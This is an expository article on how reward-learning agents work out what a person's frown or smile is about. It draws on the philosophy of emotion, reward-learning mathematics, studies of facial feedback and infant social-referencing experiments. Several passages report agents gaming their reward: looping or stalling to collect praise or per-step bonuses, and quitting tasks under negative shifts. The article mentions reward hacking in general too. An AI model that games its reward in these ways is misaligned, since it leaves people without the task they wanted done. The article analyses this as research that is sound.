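# How reward-learning systems infer what a human emotional reaction is about

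## What does it mean for a reaction to be about something?

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their behavior instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote down. Some of these systems learn from faces, voices and other signs of emotion, which are attractive as training data because people produce them all day without extra effort. But a smile or a frown shows only that someone is pleased or displeased, so the system still has to infer what the person is reacting to.

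A robot in a kitchen sets a cup down on the table. A phone rings. The person at the table frowns. The frown could be about any of these:

- the way the robot put the cup down, which was loud
- the cup, which is chipped, or belongs to somebody else
- the place where the cup now stands, next to a laptop
- something the robot did several seconds earlier, or looks about to do
- the phone, or the person who is probably calling
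- nothing in the room (the person slept badly)

A camera records much the same lowered brow each time, so software that labels the face "displeased" may be right in all six cases without identifying what the robot should change. Walle, Reschke and Knothe (2017), in *Social Referencing*, make a similar distinction for human observers. They hold that someone who labels a fearful face as fear has perceived only the signal. To perceive the emotion, the observer also has to understand how the frightened person relates to something in the surroundings. That something is the referent, which is the action, object, event or part of an output that a reaction is about.

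### How a machine learns what people want

The robot is an agent, a system that keeps acting and whose actions affect what happens next. At each moment it is in some state (where the cup, the arm and the person are) and takes some action (lower the cup, let go, wait). Its policy is the rule that fixes how probable each action is in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that total, the return, as

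$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average over the ways things might turn out. Because the agent maximises a sum, it will put up with a bad moment for the sake of better ones later. For the same reason, a number attached to the wrong thing can bend its behaviour long after the moment that produced the number.

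Programmers can write the reward function by hand. For a simulated walking figure, a standard test problem, they add terms for survival and forward movement and subtract a penalty for control effort. Nobody has such a formula for a well-run kitchen, and a careless one can lead to reward hacking, where the agent collects reward in ways its designer never intended. Reward learning instead infers the function from data that people provide. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lists the usual kinds of data as demonstrations of the task, preferences between two attempts at it, numerical scores and ratings.

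Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one way to treat all of this evidence. Whatever the person does counts as a choice, often an implicit one, that tends towards higher reward. Pushing the robot away counts, and so does switching it off. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) puts the idea in this form:

$$P(c \mid w,\beta)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\, r_w(\psi(c))\big)$$

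Here $c$ is the feedback the person gave. The weights $w$ set how much each feature of a situation matters, such as noise or distance from the laptop, and $r_w$ is the resulting reward. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person favours higher reward; when it is zero, the feedback is random. The learner observes $c$ and uses the formula to look for weights that would have made that feedback likely.

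In the kitchen example, the difficulty lies in the grounding $\psi$, which maps a piece of feedback to the behaviour it stands for. A demonstration stands for the demonstrated action, and a choice between two attempts stands for the chosen attempt, so designers can specify $\psi$ before learning starts. They can't do this for a frown. The learner has to use the same frown to infer both what it refers to and what it implies about the weights.

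Reward learning is ambiguous even when it is clear what a reaction is about. Yu and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning, which works from demonstrations, as inherently ill-posed because several reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour. If it is also unclear what a reaction is about, even more reward functions can fit the evidence.

### Affective signals

An affective signal is an observable sign of how a person feels, such as a facial expression, a tone of voice or a bodily response. Valence is how positive or negative the reaction is. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, which follows a framework by the psychologist Russell, pairs valence with arousal, which runs from calm to activated. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. Both dimensions describe the person's state, so a system could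 measure them perfectly without identifying what the reaction is about.

Researchers call people's reactions implicit feedback when they aren't intended to teach. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) formalises the problem of learning from them. The person has a hidden reward function, $R^{\mathcal{H}}$, which, together with the agent's behaviour, determines the probability of each reaction. The agent observes only the reactions, but must maximise the return under $R^{\mathcal{H}}$. The state includes every factor in the surroundings or the person that affects the reaction, so the ringing phone and the bad night are both part of it, although neither has anything to do with carrying cups. Cui and colleagues note that the inference is hard because a smile may express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and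 a reaction may lag behind an event or anticipate it.

A system can use the signal as the reward without inferring what it is about. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) takes roughly this approach, using a decoder to turn unprompted brain responses into reward for a simulated robot arm that carries objects around obstacles. The arm did significantly better than one that learned from sparse rewards, and about as well as one with a dense reward, which gives guidance throughout the task. This is a good result, but the setting has only one arm and one task, so a response presumably has far fewer other things to be about than it would in a kitchen.

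### Emotions, moods and their objects

Philosophers have argued over what "about" means for much longer than roboticists have. *Emotions, moods, and intentionality* starts from an everyday test, which is to ask what a person's emotion is of or about. The question is usually easy to answer for fear, sadness or anger, since the person is afraid of the tiger or angry with the child. It is harder to answer for moods. The handbook chapter *Emotions* (2017) pairs sadness with depression and anger with grumpiness, and gives the standard account of how they differ, which is that emotions have objects. A frown can come from either an emotion or a mood.

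The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) explains that Anthony Kenny distinguished an emotion's particular object, which is what the emotion is about, from its formal object, which is the property the emotion implicitly ascribes to that thing. If the person at the table is afraid for the laptop, the cup beside it is the particular object and danger is the formal object. Ronald de Sousa then divided particular objects into targets, which are specific entities, and propositional objects, which are facts or states of affairs. Annoyance at the robot has a target, while annoyance that the cup is next to the laptop has a propositional object. A robot told only that the second annoyance was about "the cup" would draw the wrong lesson, because the same cup two feet to the left would not have bothered anyone.

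Philosophers disagree about what a mood is about, if anything, and the answer affects what a learner should do with a bad-tempered user. On one view, moods have no object, so a grumpy frown expresses no evaluation of anything in the room and the learner should leave every value unchanged. Peter Goldie thinks that moods take the whole world as their object, in which case the frown expresses an evaluation of everything at once. Carolyn Price takes an intermediate view, that moods have generic objects but "watch out" for particular ones. A person in a grumpy mood would then be quicker than usual to find fault with a particular object, such as a cup.

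*Emotions without objects* (2015) takes a more radical position, arguing that even anger and fear may lack particular objects. It holds that an emotion has an object only if the emotion influences the person's thought and behaviour in ways specific to that object. Being caused by the object is not enough. The paper cites evidence from social psychology that emotions fail this test. Most philosophers and psychologists still hold that emotions have objects, but the criterion is useful whichever view is right, because it also applies to machines. By this criterion, a robot has taken a frown to be about the cup only if its later behaviour changes in ways specific to the cup.

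### Cause against object

The object of a feeling isn't always its cause, which is inconvenient because engineers know how to start looking for causes. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* entry gives the example of one person getting annoyed at another over something trivial. Drunkenness may have caused the annoyance, but nobody would say the annoyance is about drunkenness. Its object may be an innocent remark, or an insulting quality that the person only imagines the remark has. A search through real events can therefore miss the object. For example, a person may be frowning at a crack in a cup when the crack is really a hair.

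Kenny proposed a test for distinguishing an emotion's object from its cause, which Ellis (1970) quotes and attacks in *Causes and Objects of Emotions*. If "A was angry because p" can be true only when A knows or believes that p, then p belongs to the object of the anger. Otherwise, p is a cause. The test works well in simple cases. For example, "He is melancholic because of his liver trouble" can be true of a man who doesn't know he has liver trouble, so the liver trouble is a cause.

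Ellis first objects that Kenny's test is circular. To apply it, one must already know whether to withdraw the sentence on finding that A does not believe that p, which is most of what the test was meant to tell us. He then describes the leader of a country at war who learns that his generals have lost another position, goes white, and shouts at his secretary for standing around. The leader could be angry at the secretary, with the generals' incompetence as the cause, or angry at the generals and merely venting on the secretary. Ellis thinks either description will do and that nothing decides between them. In a second version, the leader broods for some hours before flaring up at the secretary. Here the generals are plainly a cause of his short temper. But that explanation works only if the leader believes they are incompetent, so by Kenny's test they should be the object of his anger.

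Ellis concludes that people can sometimes draw the distinction and sometimes cannot. His case against a general criterion looks sound, but half of Kenny's test still holds, and that is the half that is useful for a robot. If the person has not noticed the cup, the frown is very unlikely to be about the cup (Ellis is inclined to say the same about the unsuspected liver). If the person has noticed it, that is only weak evidence that the frown is about the cup.

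The cause of a reaction is also useful to a learner. Ellis mentions being irritated with one's friends because of a sleepless night, where the feeling is directed at something other than its cause. Suppose the person at the table really is annoyed at the cup, but would not have minded it after eight hours' sleep. The learner needs the object to know what the annoyance is about, and the cause to judge how far to trust it. Here the cause is lack of sleep, so throwing out the cup would be a mistake.

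### Four readings of one frown

Given these distinctions, the robot can interpret the frown in four ways. All four imply that something went badly and fit the scene equally well, but each leads the robot to act differently afterwards.

Under the general reading, the robot would take the reaction to mean that everything at that moment is worse, including the cup, the table, its own movement and the ringing phone, without tying the reaction to any one of them. It would lower its estimate of the whole situation and try to leave it or avoid it in future. Goldie's account of moods is similar. Walle and colleagues describe something similar in people, a diffuse response to another person's emotion, and contrast it with social referencing, in which people use someone's emotional reaction to judge an unfamiliar object or situation.

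The robot may instead take the frown to be about an action, in this case setting the cup down in that way at that moment. It would then put cups down more gently, or wait, and would have no reason to lower the value it assigns to the cup.

If the robot takes the frown to be about the cup, it would stop bringing that cup to the table or the sink, but would set other cups down exactly as before. If it takes the frown to be about a feature of the cup, such as a chip, every chipped cup in the cupboard would lose value too. Readings that attach to one referent, whether an action, an object or a feature, are object-directed, and they change only the value of that referent.

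The remaining question is whose value has changed. The person may simply dislike the cup, or the cup may leak, which would make it bad for anyone. If the robot assumed the person disliked it, it would bring them another cup and keep offering the old one to everybody else. If it assumed a leak, it would stop offering the cup at all. Philosophers have a related idea called fittingness. An emotion is fitting when its particular object really has the property that the emotion ascribes to it. Fear of a nearby shark is fitting, but fear of flying is not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because plane accidents are so rare. A nervous passenger's face is therefore good evidence of what that passenger wants, but poor evidence of whether flying is dangerous.

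Much of reward learning can leave open whether a reaction reflects the person's taste or the object's worth. In Cui and colleagues' formal problem, the agent has to perform well under the hidden reward function of the person it is watching, and taste counts as much as worth in that function. The question becomes pressing when a second person sits down at the table and the robot has to choose a cup.

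## What does an agent learn if it reads a reaction as a general rise or fall in reward?

A robot that reads a frown as a general drop in reward will avoid the scene where it saw the frown, if other scenes look better. But a person who slept badly may frown all day, in every scene the robot can reach. The robot then subtracts the same amount from the reward of every scene, and a short calculation shows what that does to its behaviour.

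### The same number added everywhere

Let $c$ be the number, positive for a cheerful user and negative for a grumpy one, and let the robot add it to every reward. If the task never ends, the return of any policy becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (R_t+c)\;=\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t\;+\;\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

because $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ when $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=-0.2$, every policy loses exactly 2. The best policy is still the best and the worst is still the worst, so a robot that plans well will do just what it would have done without the frown. The general reading is harmless here, and also useless.

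Most household jobs end, though, so an attempt that lasts $T$ steps collects $c$ only $T$ times. Without discounting, this adds $cT$ to the total reward. Since $T$ depends on what the robot does, longer attempts collect more of $c$ than shorter ones.

Suppose the robot can carry the cup to the sink in two steps and earn 1, or shuffle about for ten steps until time runs out and earn nothing. If it reads the user's good mood as an extra $c=0.2$ of reward per step, the totals become $1+2(0.2)=1.4$ and $0+10(0.2)=2.0$. The robot then shuffles, even though nobody praised the shuffling, because taking more steps collects the bonus more times. This happens whenever $c$ is above $0.125$.

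A bad mood has the opposite effect. Suppose the robot has a third option, to abandon the job after one step and earn nothing for the task. With $c=-1.5$, finishing totals $-2$ and quitting totals $-1.5$, so the robot quits. The robot would therefore delay finishing for a cheerful person and quit for a miserable one, although neither had expressed any view about cups.

Discounting weakens the effect, but it has to be steep to make finishing score higher than stalling. At $\gamma=0.9$, stalling still scores slightly higher, 1.30 to 1.28. At $\gamma=0.5$, finishing scores much higher, 0.80 to 0.40, because the robot gives later steps little weight.

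The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average of all the reactions so far. If every reaction is higher by $c$, then the average is higher by $c$ as well, and the two cancel:

$$(R_t+c)-(\bar R+c)\;=\;R_t-\bar R$$

In the sink example, the average reward over the twelve steps of the two attempts is 0.083 without the shift and 0.283 with it. Subtracting the average from each step's reward makes finishing worth 0.83 and stalling worth $-0.83$ in both cases, so the user's mood no longer affects either value.

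But subtracting an average is a constant shift too, so it can change the ranking in a task that ends. Here it turns each uneventful step into a small penalty, which happens to encourage the robot to finish. If the real job took twenty steps, the same penalty would make quitting look better. Subtraction removes the effect of the user's mood, but it doesn't determine which level of reward should count as zero.

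A finer baseline is how well the agent does on average in the same situation. Subtracting it gives the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent usually does there. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues that treats human feedback as already being an advantage. The algorithm assumes that people praise a good action at first and gradually stop as the agent learns to choose it reliably.

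### Positive circuits

Human trainers tend to praise more than they punish. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked back at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward. The trainers gave this feedback deliberately, so it is only indirect evidence about facial expressions.

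Positive feedback can lead an agent to prefer repeating a loop to reaching its goal. If a loop brings more praise than punishment, the agent can gain more reward each time it goes around. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. Without discounting, repeating it forever gives an infinite return, which is more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. Even at $\gamma=0.99$, a loop that averages 0.5 reward per step has a return of about 50, while the trainer might press the reward key only a few times when the agent reaches the goal.

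Knox and Stone tested this with people recruited online, who taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. One key gave a reward of 1 and another gave $-1$. The software fitted a model of each person's feedback, and a planner chose the actions that maximised the model's predictions under one of five discount factors. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 fitted models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised had also created one. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had the trainers with the highest ratios of praise to punishment, which would be surprising if the models had no positive circuits.

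One fix is to set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, so the agent compares only the immediate rewards of its available actions. A constant added to all of those rewards then has no effect on its choice. However, the trainer has to approve every step, because the agent never learns what goal the steps serve.

The other fix follows from the first equation in this section. Knox and Stone made the task endless by sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water, so reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. Success was then generally high at every discount factor below 1. The farsighted agents had also learned something about the goal itself. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents at $\gamma=0.99$ still found the water, but none of those trained with $\gamma$ below 0.9 did.

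This fix works only if the constant reaches every state, which is easy in a maze of 30 cells. In a larger world, the agent mostly updates the states near it and leaves the rest at their starting value, usually zero. Generally positive feedback then gives familiar places higher values than unfamiliar ones, so the agent stays where it is and makes those places even more familiar. When Knox and Stone limited their planner to mostly local updates, the average time to first reach the water rose from 93 steps to 272, even in the endless version of the task. They suggest starting unvisited states at an estimate of the average reward, which applies the baseline idea to those states, but they did not test this.

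### Praise as a message

Loops can arise even when the trainer isn't positive overall. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog had to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house, keeping out of a flowerbed. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. They responded to each move on a slider from a mild electric shock ($-1$) to a few treats ($+1$).

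The average response was $-0.03$, so positive and negative feedback nearly balanced across the group. Yet 36 of the 39 trainers rewarded at least one loop. A six-step tour up the path, down through the flowerbed and back to the start earned an average total of 1.20. Subtracting the overall average would not remove this reward, because that average is already close to zero. The problem comes from how people distributed their feedback among the moves.

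Ho and colleagues think people produce loops because they don't mean a biscuit as something to collect. They mean it as a message that the move was right. A learner that takes feedback this way would reason about which behaviour the teacher has in mind:

$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\;\propto\;P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a candidate for the behaviour the teacher wants, $h$ is the history so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. A biscuit for a step towards the house raises the probability of every candidate that includes the step. A second biscuit for the same step makes the learner more confident but gives it no reason to walk back and repeat the step for a third.

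Ho and colleagues ran three experiments, with 180 people each, to test which kind of learner people can teach. Each participant trained one of six learning algorithms live over ten simulated days. Two treated feedback as a message, and four treated it as reward to maximise. People taught all six to stay on the path, but they were consistently better at getting the message-reading learners to the house. In the first experiment, they failed to teach the whole task to any of the reward-maximising learners, which went back and forth along the path to collect praise. A simulated teacher eventually taught the task to all of those learners by punishing wrong turns and saving its reward for the house. But people did not cut back their praise when a learner began to exploit it. The pattern was much the same when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy going to the bathroom instead of a dog.

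The interface asked for one response per move, so the pacing learners knew which move each biscuit followed and credited it to that move. Their mistake was adding the biscuits up, which is different from reading each one as a general rise in reward. A system can therefore correctly identify what a smile is about and still learn the wrong behaviour if it tries to accumulate smiles.

Knowing which move a person reacted to didn't fully settle what the reaction was about, either. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their responses, 15 were in a group that rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, so their praise seems to have been about the tile.

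In another experiment, 41 people trained a dog programmed to improve whatever they did. After seven perfect days, the six-step loop no longer earned significantly more than zero, but people were still giving the individual correct steps about 0.43 each. This partly supports the assumption that praise fades, but it had not faded to zero by then. An algorithm that reads praise purely as advantage would therefore keep treating it as evidence that the dog had done better than usual.

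People who are punished also seem to look for a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, report that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. These experiments all concern people who know they are teaching or being taught. Someone who winces at a dropped plate may not be sending a message, and the experiments don't show how far their results apply to a wince.

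### When the data cannot separate the readings

To take a frown as being about the cup, a learner needs data in which the cup varies separately from everything else. A small model makes this precise. Let the reaction be

$$y\;=\;b+w_{\text{cup}}\,x_{\text{cup}}+w_{\text{plate}}\,x_{\text{plate}}$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the object is on the table and 0 if it isn't. The weights measure how much each object contributes to the reaction, and $b$ is the part that is there whatever is on the table. The general reading puts everything into $b$, and an object-directed reading puts it into one of the weights.

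Suppose the cup and the plate always appear together and the person always frowns, with $y=-1$. Then the data determine only the sum $b+w_{\text{cup}}+w_{\text{plate}}=-1$. Setting any one of the three terms to $-1$ and the others to $0$ fits perfectly, as does any other combination that adds up to $-1$. More frowns at the same table would not help the learner choose among these, but timing or words might.

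The learner needs different tables. Four scenes cover the possibilities:

| On the table | Reaction if the cup is the trouble | Reaction if everything is | Reaction if it is the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and plate | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cup only | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Plate only | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the reactions are $-1$, $-1$, 0 and 0, the empty table gives $b=0$, the cup alone then gives $w_{\text{cup}}=-1$, and the plate alone gives $w_{\text{plate}}=0$. If the person frowns at all four tables, the same steps give $b=-1$ and a weight of 0 for both objects. Any three of the scenes are enough to solve for the three unknowns, and the fourth checks whether the model has the right form. Someone who minds only the combination, perhaps because that cup doesn't go with that plate, frowns only at the table with both. No choice of $b$ and the two weights reproduces this, so the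 model needs another term for the pair.

A learner that never sees the other tables still settles on one of the solutions that fit, and seemingly minor design details determine which one. If all three numbers start at zero and the learner adjusts them by gradient descent (small repeated corrections, each in proportion to the size of the input), they change equally and end at $-1/3$ each. The reward model that Knox and Stone used in the maze has a constant term like $b$, but its input is 0.1, whereas each object's input here is 1. With an input of 0.1, the constant would account for about half a per cent of the frown, and the cup and plate would share the rest. A designer who picked 0.1 for numerical convenience would also have strongly biased the learner against attributing a frown to a bad mood.

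Animals face the same problem. Ho and colleagues mention what Skinner called superstitious behaviour, in which an animal keeps repeating an irrelevant movement because it once coincided with the movement that produced the food.

Wrong solutions can also go unnoticed for a long time. If every table the robot can lay has both a cup and a plate on it, a robot that attributes a bad reaction to the cup will behave the same as one that attributes it to the plate. Their behavior will differ only when someone offers a choice, such as laying the cup without the plate.

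### Face valuing

Unlike the learner in the cup-and-plate example, which has a weight for the cup, the agent that Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) built in *Face valuing* has no such weight. Their task simulates choosing a grip for a prosthetic hand. An object appears, and the agent selects one of several grips, then moves forward to grasp the object. The right grip is the one the user prefers for that object. If the user dislikes what the agent is doing, they press a button that gives a reward of $-5$ and sends the agent back to choose again. Every other step, including a successful grasp, earns 0.

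The researchers compared two agents that used the same learning algorithm but observed different things. The conventional agent observed the identity of the current object and the current grip. The face-valuing agent observed neither of these, only 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, taken from a webcam. Ten times a second, it used these points to estimate how much reward to expect from each available action.

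The cup-and-plate model therefore treats the reaction as something to explain, whereas face valuing treats it as the agent's current situation, as an ordinary robot would treat the state of the table. A smile does not count as reward. The agent learns from the button that moving forward when the user looks blank or unhappy tends to bring a penalty of 5, and that moving forward when the user looks pleased does not. Because no step earns a reward above zero, the agent cannot accumulate reward by repeating actions that make the user smile, but it also receives no penalty for dawdling until the user loses patience and presses the button.

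The face-valuing agent learned to keep switching grips until the user's expression signaled that it should go ahead. In the hardest test, which had five grips and a new object in every episode, it needed an average of 137.4 button presses over 15 episodes, while the conventional agent needed 623.6. With only two grips, the conventional agent did better because it could learn the right pairings from a few presses.

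The large gap is partly due to the set-up. The conventional agent knew objects only by their identity, and no object appeared twice, so nothing it learned about one object helped with the next. In this simulation a grip was right when its width matched the object's, so an agent that observed widths might have generalised. The researchers also had only one user, who was well trained and whom they asked to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions. The user did not know which agent was running, which is a good precaution, but practised expressions are quite different from spontaneous ones.

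Face valuing can learn what a particular user's approval looks like and apply this to objects it has not encountered before. It can also keep up when the user's preferences change, because the user's face shows the new preference and the agent has no old one to unlearn. Veeriah and colleagues consider this independence from the task a strength, which it is when the agent needs to adapt quickly.

The same independence also prevents the agent from learning what the approval is about. As Cui and colleagues point out, its policy depends only on the trainer's expression and does not reason about the state of the task. The agent would still have to try grips and watch for the expression the hundredth time it saw the same cup, because it has stored nothing about cups. If the user looked away, it would have no signal to guide its choice. If the phone rang and the user smiled at the caller's name,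 the agent would go ahead with whatever grip it was using.

An agent that observed both the face and the object could in principle do better, using the expression when it first met an object and its memory afterwards. Veeriah and colleagues did not include such an agent in their comparison. The agent would also have to solve the cup-and-plate problem of working out which of the things it observed had produced the smile.

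## How do infant studies separate a change of mood from a judgement about an object?

An infant who sees an adult frown has to work out what the frown is about, just as the robot in the kitchen does. Infants can't say what they think it is about, so psychologists have to infer this from what the infants touch, avoid or look at afterwards. The most informative experiments include a second object that the adult did not react to.

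### Social referencing and its critics

Social referencing appears at about 7 to 10 months, according to *Determining the Function of Social Referencing* (Ehli, Wolf and colleagues, 2020). In a typical experiment, the infant sees an unfamiliar toy, and the mother looks at it with a posed expression, without touching it or giving instructions. By 12 months, infants usually play with the toy if she looks pleased, but they hesitate or play less if she looks afraid.

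Some experiments replace the toy with a visual cliff, a surface with an apparent drop. In a 1985 study by Sorce and colleagues, infants stayed away from the edge if their caregiver looked fearful or angry, and were more likely to try crossing if the caregiver's expression was positive (described in Smith-Flores and Feigenson, 2022, *"Yay! Yuck!" toddlers use others' emotional responses to reason about hidden objects*).

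In *The Ontogeny of Social Information Gathering*, Baldwin and Moses (1996) argued that the infant experiments didn't establish that infants were consulting others to learn about the toy or the cliff, because simpler explanations fitted the same results. They agreed that people owe much of their knowledge of the world to consulting others.

One possibility, the general reading, is that the infant catches the mother's fear and becomes wary of everything, including the toy. Another is that the infant looks at its mother because the strange toy has unsettled it and it wants comfort rather than information about the toy.

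In *Infants' ability to connect gaze and emotional expression to intentional action*, Phillips, Wellman and Spelke (2002) argue that although a mother's fearful face plainly controls her baby's behaviour, this doesn't show that the baby connects her expression with what she is likely to do. A loud noise might also stop a baby from playing, and nobody would say the baby had interpreted the noise.

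An experiment with only one toy cannot show whether the infant likes the toy less or is in a worse mood, because either would make the infant play with it for less time.

### Adding a second toy

Suppose that infants who have just seen a neutral face play for 10 seconds with each of two new toys. Other infants see an adult look at one of the toys in fear. The toy the adult looked at is the target, and the other is the distractor, an object as available as the referent but to which the reaction was not directed. The two readings predict different playing times (the numbers are invented):

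| | Target | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| After a neutral face | 10 s | 10 s |
| After a fearful face, general reading | 6 s | 6 s |
| After a fearful face, object-directed reading | 4 s | 10 s |

If only the target had been on the table, the experimenter would have seen play fall from 10 seconds to 6 or 4, and would have reported avoidance in either case. The distractor helps distinguish a general loss of enthusiasm from a judgement about the target, because only a general loss of enthusiasm should reduce play with the distractor.

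Real infants could show both a change of mood and a judgement about the target. Suppose play fell from 10 seconds with each toy to 3 with the target and 8 with the distractor. The 2-second fall for the distractor would estimate the effect of mood, and the remaining 5 seconds of the target's 7-second fall would be specific to the target. This assumes that wariness reduces play with each toy by the same number of seconds, which it may not.

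The choice of measure also matters. Many experimenters give infants a fixed time with both toys in reach, and an infant who drops one toy tends to pick up the other. Play might then shift from 10 seconds with each toy to 4 with the target and 16 with the distractor, even though the infant likes the distractor no more than before. Reporting only each toy's share of the playing time hides a change of mood. If general wariness cuts play with each toy from 10 seconds to 6, the target's share is still half. Shares can reveal an object-directed effect, but not how much general wariness came with it.

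Without the neutral condition, researchers cannot tell whether a smile raised the value of one toy or a frown lowered the value of the other. Repacholi, Meltzoff and Olsen note that infants who see a neutral expression often respond much like infants who see a positive one. If infants respond differently to a smiled-at toy and a frowned-at toy, the difference may therefore come mostly from the frown.

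### What one-year-olds do

*Evidence for referential understanding in the emotions domain* (Moses, Baldwin and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments on this question. In both, infants aged 12 and 18 months witnessed an adult's emotional outburst. In the first, 48 infants could link the outburst to a new and eye-catching object. The researchers varied whether there were any cues to what the outburst was about, such as the direction of the adult's gaze or body.

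The infants used the presence or absence of cues to decide whether the adult's outburst was about the object. If they had only picked up the adult's mood, they should have become less positive towards the object with or without the cues. In the second experiment, 32 infants had to work out which target the adult meant, and they actively checked the adult for cues. Moses and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that social referencing at any age depends on understanding what a reaction refers to.

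Repacholi (1998) tested this with two boxes. As Smith-Flores and Feigenson describe it, an adult looked into one box and expressed happiness, then looked into another and expressed disgust. Infants preferred to search the box that had apparently made her happy. Both expressions came from the same person in the same session, so the infants could not have chosen between the boxes from an overall impression of her mood. They also couldn't see inside the boxes, so they weren't simply reacting to a toy that looked nicer.

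Mumme and Fernald (2003) showed infants a televised recording of an actor responding to an object with a positive, neutral or negative face and voice, then let them play with the same objects. There were 32 infants aged 10 months and 32 aged 12 months, according to HealthDay's *Tots Tune Into TV*. *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve-Month-Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* (Rutkowska, Mermier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 12-month-olds avoided the object that had received the negative reaction and turned more often to other objects. The 10-month-olds did not show this pattern. A drop in mood would not have made the older infants turn to other objects, so this result is close to the object-directed row of the table.

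Hertenstein and Campos (2004) put a delay between the adult's display and the infant's chance to act on it. Fourteen-month-olds still acted on the display an hour later. Eleven-month-olds did so after three minutes but not after an hour. The delay is a useful addition to the distractor because a mood caught from the adult would probably fade after an hour of doing other things, while a memory about a particular object could remain.

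Phillips and colleagues measured how long infants looked instead of how they played. An adult looked joyfully at one of two toy cats, a screen closed for two seconds, and when it opened she was holding the cat she had looked at. Infants watched this until they lost interest. Then the adult sometimes looked happily at one cat but was holding the other when the screen opened. The 16 12-month-olds looked longer at this mismatch than at a scene where she held the cat she had just looked at. The 16 infants aged 8 months did not distinguish between the two scenes.

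Both cases ended with the same picture, an adult holding the second cat, so the older infants must have connected that picture with what she had looked at earlier. But her joy and her gaze always went together, so an infant who ignored the joy and expected people to pick up whatever they look at would have done equally well. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test which of the cues mattered.

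### Conflicting results at twelve months

These experiments suggest that infants begin to attach reactions to objects at around their first birthday, but the evidence is mixed. *An Examination of Referential and Affect Specificity with Five Emotions in Infancy* (2013) also used television and two toys. An actress directed a short message at one toy, first neutrally and then with anger, fear, sadness, happiness and surprise. After each episode, the infants had 30 seconds with the toys. Twenty infants aged 16 to 18 months treated the two toys differently after every emotion except sadness, while twenty infants aged 12 to 14 months treated them alike throughout.

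This conflicts with Mumme and Fernald's result, since some of the infants who failed were older than the ones who had succeeded. But with only twenty infants, the study could easily have missed a modest preference. The task may also have been harder, because an infant who has watched the same actress express half a dozen emotions has less reason to take any one of them seriously.

Rutkowska and colleagues showed 54 infants aged 12 months videos of an actor putting toys into a box. The actor's face was out of view, so only the arm's movement conveyed emotion. Adults who judged the videos beforehand saw happiness in some movements and fear or disgust in others. When the infants could reach the two toys themselves, they looked more at the one the actor had moved happily. But they touched both for equally long and were equally likely to pick up either one first.

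If the researchers had recorded only touching, they would have concluded that the infants had learned nothing about the toys. Looking takes little effort, and an arm movement is a much weaker warning than a frightened face and voice together, so the infants may have noticed a difference that wasn't worth acting on. Alternatively, the happy movements may simply have been more interesting and drawn attention to those toys, in which case the infants had made no judgement about them.

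Whether infants' responses reflect a change of mood or a judgement about the object therefore depends on their age and the task. The evidence that infants link an adult's emotional reaction to a particular object is fairly strong by 18 months. At 12 months, it is good when the adult gives clear cues with face, voice and gaze, and patchy otherwise.

### Comfort and caught fear

Baldwin and Moses's other explanation, that infants look to adults for comfort, has lasted longer. They proposed testing it by varying how well the infant knows the adult and how threatening the situation is. Infants who want comfort should look most at the people they know best, and should look more as the situation becomes more frightening. Ehli and colleagues explain that infants who want information should instead look more at an unfamiliar adult, who may seem to know more about the laboratory, and should look less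 as the threat grows, because there is less to find out about something obviously dangerous.

In most of the studies that Ehli and colleagues reviewed, infants looked more at an unfamiliar experimenter than at their mothers, which supports the view that they look for information rather than comfort. But the mother was usually close by, and an infant who is already leaning against its mother may not need to look at her for comfort. The experimenter was also usually the one who knew about the toys. One research team tried to separate expertise from familiarity by testing some infants at home, where the parent should be the expert, and the infants still looked more at the experimenter.

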